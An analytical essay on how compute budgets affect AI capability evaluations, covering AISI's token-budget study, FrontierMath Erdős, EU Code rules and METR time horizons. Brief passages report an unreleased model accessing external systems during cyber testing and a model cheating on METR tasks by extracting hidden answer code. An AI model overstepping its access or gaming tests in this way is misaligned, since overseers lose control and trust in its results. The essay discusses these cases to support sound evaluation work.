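In AISI's June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much of a model's score depends on the cap. They ran six models on five benchmarks: command-line work (TerminalBench), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro), research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), expert-knowledge questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) and medical conversations (HealthBench). AISI's existing results on two sets of cyber tasks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

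They raised the limit to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, and the cyber tests had limits of 50 and 100 million. In the main experiment, when a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier text with a summary so that it could keep working beyond the amount of text it can read at once. It could also submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if a second model judged at least three in a row to be essentially the same.

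Each model did ten runs of each task. Five runs gave feedback on whether each submission was correct, and the other five only confirmed that the answer had been saved.

| Benchmark | Usual limit and new limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Failed runs that used up their tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 14% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 39% |
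| HLE | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | under 1% |

The last two columns follow from the study's figures by simple arithmetic, and the last one covers only the runs with feedback.

TerminalBench looks nearly flat in the gains column only because published tests already allow up to 7.3 million tokens, so the step to 10 million was small. Its score was rising almost as fast as FrontierMath's for each tenfold increase in tokens, and all six models were still improving at the cap. AISI also reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks between 1 and 10 million tokens, which is much larger than the gains in the table because it starts from a lower budget.

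On TerminalBench, 39% of failed runs ran out of tokens, and a larger cap might have rescued some of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all failed runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens alone probably wouldn't have helped those runs, although the rule that ended them for repetition is also a limit the evaluators chose.

The plateau was clearest on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

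The cyber results show the opposite pattern. On 71 short tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget reached 10 million. On The Last Ones, a longer exercise with 32 milestones, two of the five models levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. Evaluators therefore need to know the score at which a model levels off as well as the token budget at which it does so.

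Newer models gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and solved those tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench. They used clearly fewer tokens on only four of the six, so most of the progress didn't come from doing the same work with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A test with a small budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is.

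Individual results vary a lot around these averages. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and the gain differed widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues used a single, deliberately simple agent design and describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra compute can achieve.

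### Longer tasks need more tokens

A cap on tokens also tends to cut off longer tasks first. AISI took 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks that at least one agent had solved, and compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. This minimum rose roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

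A token cap therefore acts as a limit on task length. Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens for a job that takes a person an hour. If token use rises in proportion to human time, a cap of 10 million rules out jobs longer than ten hours, however able the agent is. If token use rises with human time to the power of 0.7, the limit is about 27 hours. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

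For each task, AISI used the successful run that took the fewest tokens, so wasteful runs can't explain the whole pattern. But it has tested only two kinds of work, individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and it described the underlying paper as forthcoming. Its rule of thumb is also steeper than its own exponents. Under the rule, tokens rise roughly a thousandfold, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, but an exponent of 1.0 gives only a 60-fold increase. The data also exclude tasks that no agent solved within its budget. Many of those are probably long tasks that need a lot of tokens, in which case the true relationship is steeper than the fitted one.

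Even a rough relationship between a task's length and the budget it needs affects how to read a test. If an agent fails a ten-minute task and a ten-hour task under the same budget cap, the failure on the longer task is weaker evidence that the agent lacks the ability. AISI's time-horizon estimates for cyber tasks rise with the budget for the same reason.

### What "unconstrained" can mean

An evaluation without a set limit still has to stop somewhere. The evaluator could stop when performance plateaus, when the budget runs out, or after spending as much as a plausible misuser could.

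To see how much the choice can matter, suppose someone wants to use the invented AI from the earlier sections for a harmful job, again with $200 attempts and a free checker. The evaluator can afford $1,000 per job and the misuser $3,000.

| Stopping point | Budget per job | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's budget | $1,000 | 5 | 59% |
| Misuser's budget | $3,000 | 15 | 74% |
| Plateau | $7,200 | 36 | 75% |

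A risk assessment should test the model at the budget a misuser would have. The evaluator's own budget depends on grants and deadlines, not on how dangerous the model is, and in this example testing at that budget would underestimate the misuser's success rate by 15 percentage points. Testing until the success rate plateaus is safe but can waste money; here it costs up to $4,200 more per job and adds less than one percentage point to the measured success rate. If the curve flattens before the misuser's budget, though, the evaluator can stop at the plateau without estimating that budget precisely.

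It is hard to estimate how much a misuser could spend. A lone individual might have a few hundred dollars, a state might have millions, and some criminals could use stolen accounts. Evaluators should state which kind of actor they have in mind and how much that actor could spend, then test somewhat above that amount. AISI's largest cap, 100 million tokens, would cost between $100 and $1,000 at an assumed average price of $1 to $10 per million tokens, and a well-funded group could pay many times that. AISI reports that the latest models score even higher on its cyber tasks with budgets above 100 million tokens.

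Testing only at the highest plausible budget would miss how a model performs at low budgets, which shows how widely accessible a capability is. Suppose two models both succeed on 60% of harmful tasks at 100 million tokens, but one of them reaches that rate at 1 million. They are equally useful to a state, but the model that needs only 1 million tokens is within reach of far more people.

The person paying may also intend no harm. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In such a case, the relevant budget is what the developer gives its own agents, which may be more than most outside misusers could afford.

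### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI has tested models on the same mathematics problems with a fixed budget and with a much larger one. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced the set of 68 conjectures, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and apparently most difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs automatically.

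*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture and stopped any attempt that reached $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more. Total spending on Astra exceeded $220,000.

| Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|
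| 2 of 68 | How many of these problems does Astra solve with one attempt and $300 each? |
| 5 of 68 | What is the least we can say Astra can do when someone spends far more? |
| About $10,000 per solution | What does a solution cost on average under the $300 limit? |

The score of two is the figure to use for comparing models, because all five models worked under the same rules. A mathematician with $300 can also use it to judge what to expect from an attempt at a problem of this kind. The score of five is better evidence about Astra's ceiling, but it isn't a benchmark score, because budgets, set-ups and the number of attempts varied between problems.

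A pricing mistake shows how much the exact limit can matter. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an earlier model, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost $545–572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but this cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra received the wrong figures while it worked. When it had really spent $300, they showed $140 left, and it might have worked differently if they had shown that its budget was gone.

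The other three solutions were more expensive, at about $67,000 each if the $220,000 includes the roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Some of that money went to solving the same problems again, so a better-planned search might have been cheaper.

The failures don't establish a ceiling either. Astra made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, about three per problem, and solved none. If the attempts were independent, an average success rate above about 1.7% is unlikely. But if Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a particular problem on each attempt, it would still fail all three attempts about 30% of the time. Astra solved five problems, two of them in only one of three attempts.

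Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, 2026, counting solutions from any source. Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The total doesn't show what Astra would achieve with more money, because other systems and possibly people contributed, but it does show that the $220,000 Epoch AI spent left most of these 17 problems unsolved.

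Counts of successes can be good evidence about a ceiling even when nobody reports the failures. One verified proof shows that a system can produce such a proof, however many attempts it took. But the failures matter for estimating a success rate or a cost. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticizes OpenAI for omitting this information about results it announced in August 2026. The company admitted to failures on other major problems but didn't say how many there were or what they cost in total.

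Open problems also change the human side of the comparison, because mathematicians worked on them without a deadline. The Erdős conjecture that Astra disproved for $405 dates from 1931. Mathematicians had decades to disprove it but hadn't, although nobody knows how many hours they spent on it.

These scores are also lower bounds because they count only formal proofs. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Astra may have found correct arguments that it couldn't formalise for $300.

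### Whether anyone can observe a ceiling

If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test hasn't found its ceiling. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling severe risks, states that any one-time test gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound.

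This objection is fair for claims about what a model could do with infinite compute, but a risk assessment needs an upper bound only for budgets that somebody might actually spend. If a plausible misuser could pay $3,000 and the evaluator has tested up to $5,000, it doesn't matter much that the curve would rise again at $500,000. When testing that far is too expensive, the evaluator has to extrapolate. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. It is also working on finding the smallest informative budget, by checking whether more compute still lets the model solve new tasks.

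Extrapolating from data like the TerminalBench results is risky. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in tokens, going from 10 million to 100 million would add about nine points. But that rate was estimated from a step from 7.3 to 10 million, and the curve could flatten or steepen between 10 and 100 million.

A flat curve doesn't prove a ceiling either. McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total budget into ten short runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On HealthBench, where long runs had stopped improving, this raised the share of cases above a set score from 50% to 78%. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator therefore has to try several ways of using a budget before treating a plateau as the model's limit.

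Even then, someone may later find a better agent design or set of tools. Any upper bound from testing is therefore a judgement with a safety margin. The margin should be larger if the curve was still rising or the evaluator tried only one method.

### Feedback that may not exist outside the test

Someone misusing an AI may have no way to check when it has succeeded. In that case, a test that gives the model feedback on whether each answer is right could overstate the danger.

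The size of the problem depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the usual limit to their own, HLE scores rose by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it. FrontierMath scores rose by almost the same amount in both cases, 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it. The cyber tests all included feedback, and there is no comparable measurement for them.

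The runs without feedback don't fully answer the objection, because a model still got credit if any of its answers was right. McFadyen and colleagues also scored models on only their first or last answer. This lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a right answer once they had found it. A small pilot suggested that another language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

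Correctness feedback is often realistic for software, because a person or an agent can run a program and see whether it works. A question about medicine or chemistry may have no quick test, and finding a mistake may be expensive. McFadyen and colleagues therefore consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

Evaluators can handle the remaining uncertainty by reporting results with and without feedback, and by scoring the answer the model would have submitted. A risk assessment should use the result with feedback if a misuser could plausibly check the answer. If checking would take weeks or expensive equipment, the evaluator should include that time or equipment in the misuser's budget instead of assuming that nobody could do it.

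### Capabilities that few people can afford

Another objection is that an expensive capability poses little risk until its price falls. If an attack costs $100,000 in tokens, most people can't afford it, and those who can may already be able to hire experts.

This justifies reporting the cost beside the result, but it is a poor reason to stop the test early, because prices can fall faster than defenders can prepare. If the price of a capability fell tenfold each year, which is within the range of some of the estimates given earlier, something that costs $10,000 today would cost $100 in two years. If the price fell 40% a year, it would still cost $3,600. A high-budget test gives warning before the capability becomes cheap, which a test that stops at $100 cannot do.

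Some results also have to be paid for only once. Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture cost $405 to find, but anyone can now read it for free. If a harmful result is as easy to copy, the cost of finding it limits the danger much less than it would if every user had to pay it. The objection is stronger for harms that need new work for each victim, because the misuser then pays each time.

High-budget testing is also too expensive to do for every task. Tasks that take humans little time rarely need many tokens, so the evaluator can spend most of the money on the long tasks that a small token cap would have cut off.

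### What the rules require

The most detailed rules on effort are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter is for developers of models that pose systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply with the law in other ways, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the law began on August 2, 2026.

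*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods, such as adjusting test-time compute, to reduce the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. At a minimum, their evaluations must match what relevant misusers could get out of the model and how the developers expect people to use it. Developers must also give their evaluation teams enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs.

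The requirement to match misusers supports testing up to a misuser's budget instead of stopping at what the evaluator can afford. But the appendix on evaluations doesn't specify a number of tokens or an amount of money. The only figure it gives for the length of a test is 20 business days, as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. Leaving out a fixed number of tokens is reasonable because it would soon be out of date. Without one, however, the developer decides what budget is adequate, and outsiders can judge that decision only if the developer publishes the budget and the kind of misuser it had in mind.

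Some developers already report part of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' practices with the Code, records flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

OpenAI's statement that test results are lower bounds helps readers interpret a score, but it doesn't set how much compute a tester must spend. In August 2026, eWeek reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies alongside it for models under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, provides for Risk Reports and outside review of them. These reports would be a natural place to publish the budget for each test and whether scores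 were still rising when the test ended.

The Code also contains an exemption that could let developers rely on small-budget tests. Developers don't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on a set of lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. But the AISI study found that newer models often outperform older ones only at large budgets, so two models could tie on a lightweight benchmark and differ on a long task. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement errors. For that margin to be meaningful, a developer would have to test at least some long tasks at a high budget before claiming that the two models are similarly safe.

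## METR's time horizon read as working time, as affordability and as a ceiling

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR doesn't hold time or money equal in this measurement, yet readers use the result to judge how fast agents work, whether they are affordable and the most they could do. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls the chart of rising horizons an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers, so misreading it can affect large investments.

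### How METR computes a horizon

METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR's David Rein gave examples in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast episode recorded in September 2025. Picking the file most likely to contain a password from a list of file names takes a few seconds. Repairing a language model after someone has scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words takes about eight hours.

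METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. It labels the task with the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time.
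3. It fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the human time, h the horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

With an invented horizon of 4 hours and b = 0.6, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
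|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes. It still solves 30% of the 16-hour tasks, so its horizon isn't the longest task it can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises the measure as the longest task an agent can complete, but then describes the method correctly.

METR uses people's times only to measure how hard each task is, not to compare their performance with the agent's, and it leaves out their failed attempts. On a task that takes people two hours, the agent could take ten minutes or three hours, and spend $1 or $50, without changing its horizon.

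Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 17 hours according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

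The newest time horizons are also the least certain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. In the version METR (2026) released in January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

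Multiplying human time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the increase in the horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that easier range.

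### Working hours and speed

In a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, first author of the paper that introduced the time horizon, described it as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. He said it isn't how long an AI can work independently. Serial labor is work that people can't simply divide among themselves. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't give an agent a 1,000-hour horizon, because that is a one-hour task done a thousand times.

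News reports and newsletters often confuse the time horizon with the AI's working time. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes METR as testing "how long" AI systems can autonomously handle difficult tasks, although it then gives the human time correctly. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) treats the horizon as a speed, claiming that the latest models solve "8-hour expert tasks in under two hours". METR doesn't publish agents' completion times, because they vary greatly with the company running the model and the agent's set-up. It says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

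That makes the claim plausible for some tasks, but the time horizon isn't evidence for it. If an agent needs two hours for a task that takes a human 12 hours, running it on chips twice as fast will cut that to one hour. Its time horizon will stay the same unless the agent had been running into METR's time limit.

Doubling the horizon doesn't simply double an agent's ability either. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. If the invented agent's horizon doubled from 4 hours to 8, its success rate would rise from 50% to 60% on 4-hour tasks and from 70% to 78% on 1-hour tasks.

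Arguments about takeoff depend on how AI affects research speed, which the time horizon doesn't measure. Kwa says that converting a horizon into an effect on speed would require data, from a source like screen recordings, on how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

### Jobs shorter than the horizon

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can take over any job of less than 12 hours, most obviously because the horizon is based on a 50% success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a chart built on that threshold doesn't measure reliable performance at all, and points out that METR's 80% horizons are much shorter.

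Kwa agrees that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. The fit has too few parameters to describe the top of the curve separately, so nobody should take literally the invented curve's result that success reaches 98% only on tasks that take a person 22 seconds. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could therefore be either reliable or unreliable on ten-minute jobs.

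A 50% average can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original suite. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If a manager can learn to recognise the tasks in the first group, the agent is useful for tasks well above its 80% horizon, but otherwise someone has to check all its work.

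The human times assume a worker who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to fixes that take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR's 2025 follow-up found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen than for software tasks. That gap has probably narrowed since, given how well agents now do on OSWorld. Newer evidence suggests that agents are weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America, the November tasks included designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the agents' designs useful.

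OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real work inside the company on their own. In October 2026, they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. By comparison, an agent with a 16-hour horizon and the steepness in the table would succeed on about 73% of three-hour tasks. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so a manager at OpenAI would learn more from that breakdown than from the length of the job.

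Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

### Ord's argument about cost

An agent's horizon also doesn't measure what the work would cost a buyer. Few of METR's tasks require efficient use of a limited resource, according to a METR statement quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*.

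*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) asks whether time horizons are rising partly because spending is rising. It defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's time horizon, divided by the hours the task takes a person. An agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If horizons and the cost per attempt both triple, the hourly cost stays the same, but if the cost per attempt grows faster, agents become more expensive relative to people even as their horizons lengthen.

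METR told Ord that its total spending wouldn't answer his question. He says METR runs agents until their performance levels off and doesn't mind overspending, so the total is sometimes many times what was needed to get the result.

Ord therefore used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots each agent's time horizon against the money spent. Both axes are logarithmic, so each constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs lie further to the left. The human curve roughly follows such a line, because paying a human for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then flatten.

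Ord marked two points on each agent's curve. The sweet spot is where the cheapest line just touches the curve. Each extra 1% of spending raises the horizon by more than 1% before that point and by less than 1% after it. The saturation point is where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so a 10% increase in spending raises the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

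At the sweet spots, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. A human engineer cost $120. Further along the curves, agents cost much more:

| Agent | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its final plateau starts |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

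GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs roughly 25 times as much. An attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task cost $525, while an engineer would have charged $180.

Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord concluded that growing spending on computing partly drives METR's trend, and that real use of agents will lag increasingly far behind it. He called the evidence for rising hourly costs moderate.

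The comparison with $120 is, if anything, generous to the agents. An agent fails half the time at its horizon, so under the earlier break-even rule it is worth trying only at $60 an hour or less, before review costs. GPT-5 meets that threshold at 45 minutes but not at two hours, so the longest task on which it was worth trying was between those lengths.

### How well the cost argument holds up

Ord lists several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covers only a few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date, so a rise over time has to be inferred from the link between cost and horizon. Some curves jump at the end because the models didn't submit an answer until the last moment. These models were presumably making progress while their curves looked flat, so it's hard to tell where the plateau starts.

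The prices are a more serious problem. METR had estimated the cost of OpenAI's models from the prices of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. Rein said in the podcast that METR was using a limit of about 8 million tokens, which made runs on longer tasks at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert. If that limit applied to o3, an attempt could have cost $525 only if tokens averaged about $66 per million. At $10 per million, the top of the range assumed earlier for AISI's tests, 8 million tokens would cost $80, or $53 per human hour, which is just under the threshold of $60.

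A later METR chart partly avoids the pricing problem by counting tokens instead of dollars. Ord found the same link between horizon and spending in that chart, but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. The link therefore looks more reliable than the claim that agents already cost as much as people.

AISI's measurements on cyber tasks show the same pattern. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The budget per hour of human work at the horizon rose almost threefold, from 1.25 million to 3.6 million tokens. At $1 to $10 per million tokens, the larger allowance costs at most $36 an hour. The hours added to the horizon cost more each than the first two, but still much less than an engineer's time.

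The agents' gains also flattened in METR's more recent NanoGPT runs, which fits Ord's curves. But the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because experiments made up most of the cost of METR's runs, while Ord's chart includes only tokens.

Another reply is that costs do rise, but a constant hourly wage may undervalue longer tasks. At a constant wage, a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If longer tasks are worth more than that, agents could be worth a higher hourly cost. This is a good reply when no suitable person is available or the result is urgent. It is weaker for an employer who could hire someone at the usual wage, because the most the employer can save is that wage, however valuable the work.

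Spending at OpenAI shows that some users will pay this much. In October 2026, the median researcher's daily use of agents there would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. That is twice the $1,200 that eight hours of a person's work costs at the $150 an hour METR assumed for NanoGPT contributors. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its real cost is lower. Still, when it asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

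The lag between the chart and affordable work depends on how quickly prices fall. An hourly cost of $350 would fall to $60 in 8 to 13 months if the price of a given result fell by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, and in about three and a half years if it fell by 40% a year. With horizons doubling every four months, a one-year lag would leave the affordable horizon at an eighth of the headline figure. Ord predicts that the lag will keep growing, but that would happen only if the hourly cost of the newest agents kept rising relative to wages, and his data don't show whether it does.

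Real use does seem to lag, though cost may not be the main reason. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with company data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. These ratios are rough, because he estimated the METR figures from scores on a general capability index. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. OpenAI's figures partly support this, since its agents still fail on about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks even though its researchers can spend thousands of dollars a day on agents.

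### Horizons at larger budgets

A time horizon can also look like the limit of what a model can do, particularly if METR runs agents until they stop improving. METR says its method doesn't fully specify a budget for tokens or other resources. It considers this omission less important if agents stop improving at a cost well below the human one. The budget matters more if an agent is still improving when its tokens cost about as much as paying a person to do the task.

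METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, but it published the GPT-5 cost chart partly to show that it might have stopped that model too early. A model may need far more than the 8 million tokens Rein mentioned. In AISI's cyber tests, the larger budget raised the best models' time horizon from 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from around 40 minutes to 4 hours. A risk assessment based on the smaller budget would have underestimated the length of attack task that these models could complete by a factor of about six or seven.

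The invented job shows how much the horizon of the same model can change with the number of attempts. The job takes an expert 8 hours, and the AI succeeds on 20% of such jobs with one attempt and 53% with four. On a curve as steep as the one in the table, a 20% success rate at 8 hours implies a horizon of 48 minutes, while 53% implies one of about 10 hours. The 10-hour figure is only relevant to someone who has a checker and can pay for four attempts.

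Tokens weren't the only limit in AISI's tests, however. AISI found that token use rose with human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so 20 times as many tokens should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold if the budget had been the only limit. The horizon rose sevenfold, so many of the longer tasks must have been too hard for other reasons.

The token budget affects how fast the time horizon grows as well as how long it is. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the horizon of the best models rose about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. It had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller budget. On a trend 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow by a factor of 17 in a year instead of 6. These factors are only a rough guide, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the comparison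 of slopes. A forecaster who extends a trend measured at a fixed small budget could still be badly wrong about the models' abilities, while the high-budget trend may describe work that few people can yet afford.

AISI cites a more extreme case from MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models have to recreate existing programs. With up to 1 billion tokens, a recent model got further than its predecessors on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. The full token budget would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at $1 to $10 per million tokens, and a week of the engineer's time costs $4,800 at $120 an hour, so the model may or may not have been cheaper. A test capped at 8 million tokens would not have revealed this ability.

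METR's warning about time horizons above 16 hours concerns a limit of the test that more tokens can't remove. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks in a suite, the data can't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. The 17 hours that One Useful Thing gives for Mythos Preview is therefore a poor estimate of a ceiling, even at METR's own budget.

### What to report beside a horizon

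The time horizon is most useful for measuring how quickly agents are becoming able to do harder tasks of the kind METR tests. Kwa stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, and considers the slope more important than any single model's value. Errors in individual values also affect the slope much less over a long period. Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours is about 14 doublings above the 2 seconds of GPT-2, the oldest model on the chart, so a twofold error in either changes the average doubling time by only about 7%. Over a few months, the same error could hide a real acceleration or create a false one.

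Someone interested in speed, cost or capability limits needs additional measurements from the same runs:

| Question | Report beside the horizon |
|---|---|
| How fast is the work done? | Elapsed time of each run, the number of agents working in parallel, and the time people spend prompting and checking |
| Is it cheaper than a person? | Cost per attempt at each task length, including failures and review, with the human wage and the date of the prices |
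| What is the most the model can do? | The horizon at several budgets, whether it was still rising at the largest, and how the scoring treated cheating |

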